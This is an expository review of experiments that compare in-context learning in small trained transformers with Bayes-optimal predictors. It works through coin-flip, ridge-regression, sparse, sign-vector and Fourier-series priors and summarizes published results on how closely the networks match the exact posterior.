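# Testing trained transformers against the Bayes-optimal predictor on tasks with known priors

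## What is the Bayes-optimal predictor, and why compare a transformer with it?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models, takes in a sequence and predicts what comes next. A trained transformer can often pick up a new task from examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could translate a French word into English after being given a few French words paired with their translations. The network's weights stay fixed, and only the prompt, meaning the examples or tokens that come before the prediction, carries information about the task. It is hard to judge how good this adaptation is on ordinary text, because nobody knows the distribution that produced the text or can calculate the best prediction from a given prompt.

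With synthetic tasks, the experimenter specifies a distribution over tasks, trains a small transformer on sequences generated from it, and uses probability theory to work out the best possible prediction for each prompt. The Bayes-optimal predictor makes these predictions, so it has the lowest expected loss under the chosen distribution.

In this literature, a task is the hidden rule behind one sequence, such as the bias of a coin or the weight vector of a linear function. The experimenter draws tasks from a distribution called the task prior. For each training sequence, a program draws a task from the prior, generates outputs from it, and passes the outputs, but not the task, to the transformer, which predicts each output from the ones before it. A sequence of twenty coin tosses therefore supplies twenty prediction problems, with prompts of zero to nineteen tosses. Gradient descent then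 adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, follow the usual practice of generating a fresh batch at every training step, so no sequence is reused. In some experiments, though, the tasks come from a finite list, which then acts as the prior. After training, the experimenter freezes the weights, draws new tasks, and compares the network's predictions with the Bayes-optimal ones.

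### A coin with a hidden bias

Suppose a coin gives a one with probability either 0.2 or 0.8, and the two biases are equally likely. The prompt contains three ones and one zero. What is the probability that the next toss gives a one?

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a given task. For the 0.8 coin it is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024, and for the 0.2 coin it is 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064. Bayes' theorem multiplies each likelihood by the prior probability of its task and rescales the products so that they sum to one; the result is the posterior, the distribution over tasks given the prompt. Since the two priors are equal here, the posterior odds are 0.1024 to 0.0064, or 16 to 1 in favor of the 0.8 coin. To predict the next toss, one averages the two coins' predictions with these weights:

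$$\tfrac{16}{17}\times 0.8+\tfrac{1}{17}\times 0.2=\tfrac{13}{17}\approx 0.765.$$

This average is the posterior predictive, the distribution of the next output given the prompt, averaged over tasks by their posterior probability. With $\theta$ for the task, $D$ for the prompt and $y$ for the next output, the general formula is

$$p(y\mid D)=\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid D)\,p(y\mid\theta,D),$$

where an integral replaces the sum if the tasks form a continuum.

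With a different prior, the same prompt has a different optimal answer. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the posterior predictive probability of a one is the number of ones plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula for its own coin example. For this prompt, the answer drops to 4/6, about 0.667. The raw frequency of ones, 0.75, lies between the answers under the two priors and is optimal under neither.

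The two priors also lead to predictions that depend on the counts in different ways. With two possible coins, each observed one multiplies the posterior odds of the coin that favors ones by four, and each zero divides them by four. Only the difference between the counts matters, so two ones give the same prediction, 13/17, as three ones and a zero. Under the uniform prior, two ones give 3/4, while three ones and a zero give 4/6. Comparing a trained network's predictions on these two prompts can therefore reveal something about the prior they follow that its average loss alone would not.

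### Why training favors this predictor

Training pushes a network toward the Bayes-optimal predictor because of how the program generates the data, even though the training procedure doesn't explicitly use Bayes' theorem. In a million training sequences drawn from the two-coin prior, an average of 54,400 open with one, one, one, zero. The 0.8 coin produced 51,200 of these, of which 40,960 continue with another one. The 0.2 coin produced the other 3,200, of which 640 continue with a one. The network sees the same prompt in all 54,400 cases, so it must give the same prediction for each. The prediction that fits best is the share that continue with a one, which is 41,600 out of 54,400, or 13/17. This is the Bayes-optimal prediction, because each coin appears among these sequences in proportion to its posterior probability. Ortega and colleagues describe such training data as Bayes-filtered.

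The general proof depends slightly on the loss. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the outcome that occurred. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, give a short derivation for it. Let $q(\cdot\mid D)$ be the model's predicted distribution. For a fixed prompt, the outcomes follow the posterior predictive $p(\cdot\mid D)$, so the expected loss is the cross-entropy between $p$ and $q$, which splits into two parts:

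$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(y\mid D)]=\mathbb{E}_D\big[H(p(\cdot\mid D))\big]+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot\mid D)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid D))\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Because the entropy $H$ does not depend on the model, lowering the loss must move $q$ closer to the posterior predictive on average.

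For squared loss the model outputs a single number $f$, and the target is the mean $m$ of the posterior predictive. Write $y-f$ as $(y-m)+(m-f)$ and square it. For a fixed prompt (including the query input, if the task has one), the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2\mid D]=\mathbb{E}[(y-m)^2\mid D]+2(m-f)\,\mathbb{E}[y-m\mid D]+(m-f)^2.$$

The middle term vanishes, because $m$ is by definition the average of $y$ given the prompt. Averaging over prompts then gives

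$$\mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(y-m)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(f-m)^2].$$

The left side is the model's excess loss over the Bayes-optimal predictor, and the right side is the mean squared distance between their predictions. So an experimenter can measure the excess loss without using any outcomes, by running both predictors on the same prompts and computing this distance.

The step that removes the middle term assumes that the test tasks come from the training prior. If they don't, the average of $y$ given the prompt is no longer $m$, so the middle term remains and can be negative. A transformer may then score better than the predictor calculated from its training prior, which is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

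### The gap to Bayes, and what no predictor can remove

The gap to Bayes is the model's expected loss minus that of the Bayes-optimal predictor on the same sequences. In the coin example, it reveals a mistake that is hard to see in the total loss. For the prompt with three ones and a zero, the Bayes-optimal predictor under the two-coin prior has an expected squared loss of 13/17 × 4/17, about 0.180. Of this, 0.16 is the randomness of the toss, which would remain even if the bias were known. The other 0.020 comes from uncertainty about which coin produced the prompt. A network that wrongly answered 4/6 would add a gap of about 0.0096, for a total near 0.190. The Bayes-optimal predictor would also incur roughly 95 percent of that total, so a plot of total loss would hardly show that the network was using the wrong prior.

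Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, write the total risk under squared loss as the gap to Bayes plus the posterior variance, which is the uncertainty about the task that remains after the prompt. A better architecture or more training can shrink the gap but doesn't affect the posterior variance. Only a longer prompt reduces the posterior variance, and only on average, since an unlucky toss can increase it. For log loss, Ortega and colleagues show that the Bayes-optimal predictor's average excess loss per symbol, compared with a predictor that knows the true task, falls in proportion to one over the sequence length. In the two-coin case, the excess over the whole sequence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however long the sequence is.

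Published risk figures are not always directly comparable, because papers define risk differently. Wakayama and Suzuki score a prediction against the noiseless value of the hidden function, so their risk does not include the observation noise. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, score against the noisy output, so even the lowest achievable risk includes the noise variance. They also measure "excess risk" relative to the best model of the simplified one-layer kind that they analyze. That model need not be Bayes-optimal, so a model with zero excess risk can still have higher risk than the Bayes-optimal predictor.

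### When the match would be exact

Both proofs identify the minimum of the training loss. Whether a real network reaches it depends on three conditions, which Aswadi and colleagues list as sufficient capacity, infinite data and perfect optimization. The network must be able to represent the posterior predictive, the training set must stand in for the whole distribution, and gradient descent must find the minimum. Every training run falls short of at least the last two, so there is normally a small gap between the network and the Bayes-optimal predictor, even when nothing has gone wrong.

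The capacity condition is the easiest to break on purpose. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks that received only the last few observations of each sequence. Short windows badly hurt performance. Lengthening the window to cover the full sequence almost closed the gap on some tasks, but on others performance stopped improving before the window was that long. In preliminary runs on a subset of the tasks, the effects of capacity and optimization were also hard to separate. Layers three units wide would in principle have been enough for the prediction tasks, but the smallest networks needed more training steps and converged less steadily, so the team used layers of 32 units.

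Even an ideal network matches the Bayes-optimal predictor only on prompts that the prior can generate. If the prior contains only two coins, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, a prompt with both heads and tails has probability zero. The posterior is then undefined, and the training loss does not constrain the network's answer.

Theory determines the optimal predictions for a given prior, but experiments are needed to establish how closely a network of a given size matches them after a given amount of training, on which prompts it deviates from them, and whether its errors look random or like the predictions of some other prior. Close agreement would not by itself show what the network computes internally, since different posteriors can yield the same predictions.

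### The first experiments, 2019 to 2022

Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind made this argument in 2019, before it was applied to transformers. They were writing about meta-learning, which trains one system across many tasks so that it adapts quickly to new ones. They had in mind recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory state forward. As an illustration, they trained a network of 20 LSTM cells (a common recurrent design) to predict tosses of a coin with unknown bias, using 1,000 batches of 100 ten-toss sequences. When plotted in two dimensions, the network's memory states formed a lattice much like the table of head and tail counts that a Bayesian would keep.

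Mikulik and colleagues, also at DeepMind, turned the illustration into a systematic test in 2020. They picked ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks (repeated choices between two levers with unknown payoffs), all with optimal solutions they could compute exactly. The prediction tasks used coins, three-sided dice, exponential variables and Gaussian variables, in sequences of twenty steps. Each prediction network trained for ten million steps with batches of 128 sequences. They then summed the KL divergence between the optimal and learned predictions over each sequence, averaged it over 500 sequences, and repeated this for ten training runs per task. The trained networks' behavior was virtually indistinguishable from the optimal solution, but their internal states matched the optimal predictor's less closely. The team could translate the networks' memory states into the optimal predictor's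 statistics with little error, but translation the other way sometimes failed, probably because a network may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different states although the Bayes-optimal prediction after both is the same.

Müller and colleagues brought transformers into this area in 2021 with models they called prior-data fitted networks. They wanted a transformer trained on samples from a prior to approximate the posterior predictive in a single pass, because for most priors it has no closed formula. They first tested a Gaussian process with fixed settings, which is a prior over functions whose posterior predictive can be calculated exactly. The network's means and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones, and the fit improved as the number of training datasets grew. They then gave the Gaussian process uncertain settings, for which no exact formula exists.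 The network reached a lower log loss than two standard approximation methods and ran more than 200 times faster. The comparison with exact answers in the first case makes the result in the second much more convincing.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, were the first to apply the idea to language models, according to a later survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). They modelled each document as the output of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token from each, with transition probabilities set by a latent "concept". Assuming that the language model fits this distribution exactly, they proved that under certain conditions its predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows, even though a prompt that strings together unrelated examples is an unlikely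 document. The proof is about the posterior predictive itself, so it cannot show that a trained transformer computes it. In their experiments on a small synthetic dataset, larger models were more accurate in context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which does not sit well with the assumption of an exact fit. A likely reason for the difference is that such prompts are rare in the training distribution, so the training loss is a poor measure of how a model handles them.

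In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on linear functions in 20 dimensions, an experiment that most later work copies. The prior over weight vectors was a standard Gaussian, the inputs were also standard Gaussian, and the outputs had no noise. The model had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences. For this prior, the Bayes-optimal predictor is the least-squares fit with the smallest weight norm, which becomes exact once the prompt holds 20 examples. The transformer's squared error, divided by the dimension, was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40.

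Garg and colleagues also checked whether recall of training tasks could explain the result. The model had seen 32 million weight vectors during training, and a predictor that used the best of them would have had an error of about 0.2, hundreds of times larger than the transformer's. The absence of noise makes this benchmark unusually clean but also narrow, because the prior no longer affects the optimal prediction after the twentieth example. When the outputs are noisy, the prior matters at every prompt length, and the Bayes-optimal predictor for Gaussian weights becomes ridge regression, a form of least squares that shrinks the estimated weights toward zero.

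## Do transformers match ridge regression on Gaussian linear tasks?

For each sequence in the noisy version of the linear task, a program draws a hidden weight vector $w$ with $d$ entries from a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ in every entry. It then draws Gaussian inputs $x_i$ and computes the outputs $y_i = w\cdot x_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The transformer receives $n$ input-output pairs and a new input, called the query, and predicts the query's output.

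### Where the ridge penalty comes from

Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior density of a weight vector, given the prompt $D$, is the log-likelihood plus the log-prior:

$$\log p(w\mid D) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 - \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\|w\|^2 + \text{const}.$$

Multiplying by $-2\sigma^2$ and dropping the constant leaves the sum of squared errors plus $(\sigma^2/\tau^2)\|w\|^2$. Ridge regression minimizes exactly this kind of sum, and the number in front of $\|w\|^2$ is its penalty, $\lambda$. Least squares minimizes the first term alone. Because the expression is quadratic in $w$, the posterior is Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean. Setting the gradient to zero gives

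$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y,\qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ collects the outputs. The Bayes-optimal prediction for a query $x$ is $\hat w\cdot x$, and the variance of the posterior predictive is

$$\sigma^2\big(1 + x^\top (X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}x\big).$$

Ridge regression is therefore Bayes-optimal only with this penalty. The penalty is larger when the outputs are noisier or the prior concentrates the weights more tightly around zero. If the noise variance and the prior variance both double, the prediction stays the same but its variance doubles.

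Papers write the penalty in several ways, mostly because their scaling conventions differ. When the prior variance $\tau^2$ is 1, the penalty is $\sigma^2$. Some papers set $\tau^2$ to $1/d$ to stop the outputs from growing with the dimension, and the penalty is then $d\sigma^2$. If the squared errors are averaged over the $n$ examples instead of summed, the penalty becomes $\sigma^2/(n\tau^2)$, which shrinks as the prompt grows even though the predictor is the same. A "noise level" may also be a standard deviation, in which case a level of 0.5 means a variance of 0.25.

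### An example in two dimensions

With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the ridge penalty $\lambda$ is 0.25. If the prompt holds one example, with input (1, 0) and output 1, then $X^\top X+\lambda I$ is diagonal with entries 1.25 and 0.25, and the ridge weights are (1/1.25, 0) = (0.8, 0). Least squares, which here means the smallest weight vector that fits the example exactly, gives (1, 0). The example gives no information about the second weight, so both methods set it to zero, which is also its prior mean.

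One noisy observation reduces the variance of the first weight from 1 to 0.2 and leaves the variance of the second at 1. At the query (1, 1), the ridge prediction is 0.8 and the predictive variance is 0.2 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.45, where 0.25 is the noise variance of the new output. Least squares predicts 1, which adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 to the expected squared error. The total is less than 3 percent above the lowest possible error, even though least squares ignores the prior's effect on the first weight.

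### Which prompts separate ridge from least squares?

Testing whether a network uses the prior requires prompts on which ridge and least squares clearly disagree. Standard formulas for Gaussian inputs show which prompts these are. Several of the experiments below use eight dimensions. In that setting, with the example's variances and one input-output pair in the prompt, least squares has an expected loss of about 7.3, and ridge lowers it by less than 0.003. The improvement is small because a typical eight-dimensional input has a squared length of about 8, so adding a penalty of 0.25 barely changes the fit.

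With seven, eight or nine examples, the expected loss of least squares is infinite because the number of examples is close to the number of weights, and some prompts contain almost no information about certain directions. Least squares fits the noise in those directions with very large weights, while the ridge penalty keeps them small. The difference shrinks quickly as examples are added. Ridge's loss is lower by less than 0.01 with 20 examples, where the loss is about 0.43, and by less than 0.001 with 40 examples, where the loss is about 0.31.

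The test best distinguishes ridge regression from minimum-norm least squares when the prompt holds about as many examples as there are dimensions, because the two methods nearly coincide on very short and long prompts. In noise-free tasks they coincide at every length, because the Bayes-optimal ridge penalty is zero.

### Results without noise

Least squares is the baseline for the noise-free, 20-dimensional test of Garg and colleagues. With $k<20$ examples, the prompt determines the weights in $k$ directions and leaves the other $20-k$ undetermined. The expected error of least squares, divided by the dimension, is therefore $1-k/20$. Over 1,280 test prompts, the transformer's error fell at a comparable rate. At 20 examples its error was 0.02, which the formula gives at $k=19.6$, so the transformer was less than half an example behind least squares. Even at 40 examples, it had not quite reached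 the exact solution.

To speed up learning in this experiment, Garg and colleagues began training with inputs in a five-dimensional subspace and sequences of 11 pairs, then added one dimension and two pairs every 2,000 steps. The model trained on the full task from about step 30,000 of 500,000. Another model, trained on the full task from the start, showed no qualitative difference in accuracy.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, asked more directly which method a network's predictions follow. Their main experiments used eight-dimensional problems with standard Gaussian weights and inputs, and sequences of 40 pairs. After an architecture search, they chose a network with 16 layers, a width of 512 and four attention heads, and trained it for 500,000 iterations. They measured the mean squared difference between the network's predictions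 and those of a reference method on the same prompts. When the reference is the Bayes-optimal predictor, this difference is the gap to Bayes.

In the noise-free case, the difference between the network's predictions and those of least squares, divided by the dimension, was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Nearest-neighbor averaging, one step of gradient descent, one pass of stochastic gradient descent and ridge regression with a positive penalty all matched the network's predictions less closely. With fewer than eight examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data, and the network's predictions still matched those of the smallest one. This could be because the network learned the prior, a Gaussian centered at zero that makes small weights more probable, or because trained transformers tend toward small weights whatever the prior.

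### Does the shrinkage follow the noise?

To separate these explanations, Akyürek and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the outputs and varied both the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the prior variance $\tau^2$. For each combination, they compared the network with ridge regression under a range of penalties, averaging over prompts with fewer than eight examples. The penalty that best matched the network rose with the noise, and for every combination it was the one that minimizes the Bayes risk. A network with a fixed amount of shrinkage would have matched the same penalty in every setting.

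When the training data changed, the best-fitting penalty moved to the predicted value. This is the most direct evidence that the networks' predictions depend on the prior in the way the theory requires, although its resolution is limited because the comparison only identifies the best of the penalties tried. Shrinkage alone would have proved little, since networks of two to four layers trained without noise also came closest to ridge regression, presumably because they were too small for an exact solution.

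Garg and colleagues also took a network trained on noise-free data and tested it on prompts whose outputs had noise of variance 1. The best method for those prompts is ridge regression with a penalty of 1. The network had not needed to shrink its estimates in training, and it did not shrink them on the noisy prompts. Its error stayed close to that of least squares, except when the prompt held around 20 examples, and its error curve showed the bump that least squares produces in that region.

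Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, found the same dependence on training at noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5. A network trained at one level was nearly optimal there but suboptimal at the other. A single network trained on both levels approached the Bayes-optimal error at each, and with 20 examples in the prompt it outperformed ridge regression with any single penalty. Such a network has to adjust its shrinkage to the noise in the prompt, which the noise-free training used by Garg and colleagues did not require.

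### Implied weights

The mean squared difference measures how far apart two predictors are but not how they differ, so Akyürek and colleagues also recovered the linear function behind a network's predictions. They fixed a prompt, recorded the network's predictions on a set of new queries, and solved for the implied weights, the weight vector that best reproduces those predictions. They then compared these weights with the ones that least squares or ridge regression obtains from the same prompt.

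In the two-dimensional example, predictions of 0.8 at the query (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1) would imply the Bayes-optimal weights, (0.8, 0). Predictions of 1 and 0 would imply the least-squares weights, (1, 0). A third query at (1, 1) checks whether the network is linear, since a linear function with weights (0.8, 0) must return 0.8 there. The procedure produces a weight vector even when the network's predictions are not linear in the query, so it needs more queries than dimensions. A large leftover error then suggests that the vector describes the network badly. If the predictions are exactly linear and the queries are standard Gaussian, the squared distance between two weight vectors equals the mean squared difference between their predictions. In that case the implied weights add only the direction of a mismatch, because the difference in predictions already gives its size.

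Garg and colleagues had checked linearity differently, by holding the prompt fixed and moving the query along a random direction. For queries of roughly the usual length, the predictions closely followed the true linear function or, when the prompt had fewer than 20 examples, the part of it that the examples determine. The gradient of the prediction with respect to the query also pointed almost exactly in the direction of the part of the weight vector that the examples determine.

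Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, applied the implied-weights method to a task they call dense regression, where every weight comes from a standard Gaussian. They used 20 dimensions, up to 40 noise-free examples, and a 12-layer network trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences. For each prompt, they recovered the implied weights from 40 queries. Both the network's errors and its implied weights were close to those of least squares and ridge regression. Without noise, ridge regression with a small penalty gives almost the same weights as least squares, so the experiment supports the noise-free results above but can't show which method the network follows.

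Panwar and colleagues ran another, more revealing experiment in which the prior matters even without noise. They drew the weights from a Gaussian whose variances fell in proportion to $1/i^2$ across twenty directions, so the smallest weight vector that fits the prompt is no longer the most probable one. Suppose two weights have prior variances 1 and 0.25, and a noise-free example has input (1, 1) and output 1. Least squares gives (0.5, 0.5), but the Bayes-optimal weights are (0.8, 0.2) because the first weight is more likely to be large. In the experiment, the distance between the network's implied weights and the Bayes-optimal ones was close to zero at all prompt lengths. A general tendency toward small weights cannot explain this result, so the training prior is the natural explanation.

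Panwar and colleagues also tested whether the order of the examples affects the network's predictions. It should not affect an exact Bayesian prediction, because the posterior on these tasks does not depend on order. They tried 20 orderings of the examples at each prompt length, and the network's error hardly varied. Their networks had no positional encodings, the signals that mark each token's place in a sequence. Reordering the examples could still have changed the error, because each token in this kind of transformer can draw only on the tokens before it, so a different order changes the intermediate computations.

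### Predicting the variance as well

A network that outputs only a mean leaves half of the posterior predictive untested. In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024), the network outputs a prediction $\hat y$ and an uncertainty $\hat\sigma$, and the training loss is

$$\log\hat\sigma + \frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}.$$

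A small $\hat\sigma$ lowers the first term but magnifies any error in the second. For a given prompt, the expected loss is lowest when $\hat y$ is the posterior mean and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the expected squared error around it. This optimal variance is the expected noise variance plus the variance due to remaining uncertainty about the weights. In the two-dimensional example, these are 0.25 and 1.2.

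Liu and colleagues used eight dimensions and varied the noise from sequence to sequence, with a standard deviation usually near 1. Each weight had a prior mean of 1 and a prior variance equal to that sequence's noise variance. Because the two variances are always equal, the best mean prediction comes from ridge regression with a penalty of 1 at every noise level, except that it shrinks the weights toward a vector of ones instead of zero. The variance is harder to predict because the noise level has to be inferred from the prompt.

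Least squares has no measure of uncertainty, so Liu and colleagues estimated one from its errors on the examples in the prompt. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, least squares fits them perfectly and those errors are zero. In the two-dimensional example, the estimated variance would be zero at a query where the true variance is 1.45. A good estimate for such short prompts has to use information from training, which makes them a demanding test of whether a network uses its prior.

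The networks trained on 200,000 batches of 64 sequences, each with up to 100 examples. Each task consisted of a weight vector and a noise level. The training tasks came from a fixed pool of 4,096 or 65,536, while the test tasks were new draws from the full distribution. On the test tasks, the networks' mean predictions and average uncertainties were both close to the Bayes-optimal ones. Because errors can cancel out in an average, Liu and colleagues also measured how far each network's uncertainty was from the exact value on individual prompts. The two were still similar, and the network trained on the larger pool was closer.

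The agreement weakened when the test noise no longer came from the training distribution. Liu and colleagues raised the typical noise standard deviation from about 1 to about 4. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the original prior initially underestimated the noise, but its estimate approached 4 as the examples accumulated. The transformers deviated from this predictor, and the one trained on 4,096 tasks tended to give uncertainties like those it gave on ordinary test data. The transformer trained on more tasks came closer to the Bayes-optimal estimates, so the limited number of training tasks probably explains part of the failure, which might shrink if every training sequence used a new task.

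## Does the match hold for sparse, Fourier and Gaussian-process priors?

Gaussian weights make an easy test because the Bayes-optimal prediction is a sum of the outputs in the prompt, each multiplied by a number that depends only on the inputs. This is not true for many other priors. Suppose a task has two weights, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the prompt holds one noise-free example with input (1, 0.5). An output of 1.5 means that the weights are (1, 1), and an output of 0.5 means that they are (1, −1). At the query (0, 1), the correct predictions are 1 and −1, and no single multiplier turns 1.5 into 1 and 0.5 into −1.

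With some priors, the prediction is still linear in the outputs, but the network must learn a set of nonlinear features or a kernel, a function that sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. With others, the posterior mean is a sum or an integral without a simple formula, so researchers approximate it by sampling or compare the network with a strong conventional method instead. A network that matches a conventional method, unlike one that matches the exact posterior mean, may still be far from Bayes-optimal, because the method itself may be.

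Panwar and colleagues ran a broad set of such comparisons in 2023. Unless stated otherwise, they used the same 12-layer network (eight attention heads, width 256) and training budget as in their dense-regression test, again without noise.

### Sparse weights, sign vectors and low-rank matrices

When all training tasks came from one family of linear functions, only the standard Gaussian and skewed Gaussian priors had an exact reference at full size. On the skewed prior, the network's error and implied weights both followed those of the exact posterior mean very closely.

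In the sparse family, three of the 20 weights are drawn from a standard Gaussian and the other 17 are zero. Panwar and colleagues judged the exact posterior mean intractable, so they compared the network with Lasso, a form of least squares that penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Lasso finds the most probable weight vector rather than the posterior mean, and it assumes a Laplace prior, which is not the prior that generated these tasks. They tuned the penalty on 1,280 separate samples. The network's errors were close to Lasso's, and with more than about ten examples its implied weights identified the nonzero entries.

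In the sign-vector family, each of the 20 weights is +1 or −1, and the reference was the vector that fits the examples with the smallest maximum absolute entry. In the low-rank family, the 100 weights form a 10-by-10 matrix of rank one (the product of a column and a row), and the reference was the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The low-rank task needed a larger network, with 24 layers, 16 heads and a width of 512, and prompts of up to 114 examples. The network stayed close to the reference for sign vectors and did better than the reference for low-rank matrices. In all three families it also beat ordinary least squares and solved tasks from fewer examples than there were weights.

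These results show that the networks learned the structure of each prior, but not that their predictions were Bayes-optimal. Without noise, one can calculate how many examples are needed before the exact posterior contains only the true weight vector. Panwar and colleagues quote bounds on how many examples the conventional methods need for exact recovery.

| Family | Conventional method | Bound for that method | Examples that determine the task |
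|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 3 of 20 weights | Lasso | about 15 | 4 |
| Sign vector, 20 weights | smallest maximum entry | 10 | 1 |
| Rank-one 10-by-10 matrix | smallest nuclear norm | 57 | 20 |

For sparse weights, there are 1,140 ways to choose three positions out of 20. Four noise-free examples give four equations for three unknown weights, and with Gaussian inputs a wrong choice of positions almost surely cannot satisfy them all. A program could test all 1,140 choices quickly, so the exact posterior mean is practical to compute at this size. For sign vectors, one noise-free example is enough to identify the weights, because with probability one no two of the about one million possible vectors give the same output for the same Gaussian input.

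The networks fell far short of this on sign vectors. Their implied weights resembled the least-squares weights on short prompts and began to look like sign vectors only after about ten examples. With five examples, least squares has an expected squared error of 15, compared with 20 for an empty prompt, while the exact posterior mean has an error of zero. Panwar and colleagues suggest that short prompts leave the posterior near the prior, whose mean is zero, but this cannot explain the sign-vector result because one example reduces the posterior to a single vector. They also note that their Bayesian reading of the three comparisons assumes that the conventional methods are close to the posterior mean, and leave this to future work. For noise-free sparse and sign-vector tasks, the assumption fails on short prompts.

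The gap probably exists because the exact answer requires a search. Only one of a million candidate sign vectors reproduces a given sum, and a 12-layer network has no obvious way to find it in one pass. Noise in the outputs would make the comparison fairer, since many vectors would then remain plausible after one example.

Panwar and colleagues did compare the networks with a sampled posterior mean on smaller problems, using sign vectors with eight entries and 4-by-4 low-rank matrices. They approximated the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that draws weight vectors in proportion to their posterior probability. The networks' errors closely matched the sampler's and were sometimes slightly lower. No predictor can beat the exact posterior mean on average, so the sampler must have been inexact in those cases, as they acknowledge. Summing over all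 256 candidates would have given the exact posterior mean for the sign vectors.

They also built a family of tasks to test whether networks need the convexity conditions that guarantee recovery by conventional methods. Each weight vector was a block of ten entries from {−2, −1, 1, 2}, written twice. The network did better on this family than the sign-vector network did on its own task, and they concluded that transformers don't need these conditions. A simpler explanation is that the repetition makes the task easier. Adding the two inputs that share a weight leaves a regression with ten unknowns, which least squares solves from ten examples without using the four permitted values.

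### Gaussian weights on nonlinear features

An exact reference is easier to obtain when the function is a weighted sum of fixed nonlinear features, $f(x)=w\cdot\Phi(x)$, with standard Gaussian weights $w$. The posterior mean is then the smallest-norm least-squares fit on the features, calculated as for linear tasks. However, the network receives $x$ rather than $\Phi(x)$, so it has to learn $\Phi$ during training.

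In the degree-2 monomial task, inputs have 20 dimensions, so there are 210 possible products of two coordinates. Panwar and colleagues fixed 20 of these products for the whole training run and used prompts of up to 290 examples. On new functions built from the same 20 products, the network followed the exact posterior mean closely, although it needed slightly more than 20 examples to reach zero error. It beat Lasso fitted to all 210 products, which in turn beat least squares fitted to all 210. The network had therefore learned which products occur, since a method without that knowledge would have needed many more examples.

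The agreement was weaker for two other feature sets. Haar wavelets are step functions on the interval from 0 to 1. With 32 examples, the standard network had a loss of 0.18 and the exact reference 0.07, and a network with 24 layers, 16 heads and a width of 512 closed the gap. Random Fourier features are cosines with randomly chosen directions and phases, which stay fixed during training. With inputs of one or four dimensions, the networks did well even with many features. The clearest failure against an exact reference in these experiments was with ten dimensions, where the error was much higher than the reference's and hardly improved after about 15 examples.

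### Which frequencies does the network favor?

Fourier series give a more detailed view of the prior, because one can see which frequencies a network uses when the prompt doesn't fully determine the function. Neural networks often fit low frequencies first in ordinary training. If transformers had a similar built-in preference in context, they would fit short prompts with slowly varying functions regardless of the training prior.

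Panwar and colleagues trained a network on functions of the form

$$f(x)=a_0+\sum_{n=1}^{10}\Big[a_n\cos\tfrac{n\pi x}{5}+b_n\sin\tfrac{n\pi x}{5}\Big],$$

with inputs spread evenly between −5 and 5 and all 21 coefficients from a standard Gaussian. To recover the function that the network follows, they gave it a prompt, recorded its predictions at many new inputs, and applied a discrete Fourier transform, which splits those predictions into frequencies. This is the counterpart of implied weights for periodic functions.

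The exact answer for a prompt with one example $(x_1,y_1)$ is easy to derive. The features at $x_1$ have a squared length of 1 + 10 = 11, because each cosine-sine pair contributes one. The posterior mean is therefore

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{y_1}{11}\Big[1+\sum_{n=1}^{10}\cos\tfrac{n\pi(x-x_1)}{5}\Big].$$

Every frequency has the same amplitude, $y_1/11$, so a Bayes-optimal predictor for this prior favors none of them. The network also used all ten frequencies to a similar extent when given two examples from a function whose highest frequency was 4. With 21 examples, as many as there are coefficients, the frequencies above 4 had almost vanished. Least squares on the Fourier features, which is the exact posterior mean here, showed the same pattern.

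The result is more convincing because training favored low frequencies at the start. The first sequences contained only frequency 1, and the experimenters added another frequency every 2,000 steps. After 500,000 steps, the network showed no visible preference for low frequencies. Its errors were close to those of the exact predictor, at least on shorter prompts, and networks with 18 and 21 layers matched the exact predictor much better.

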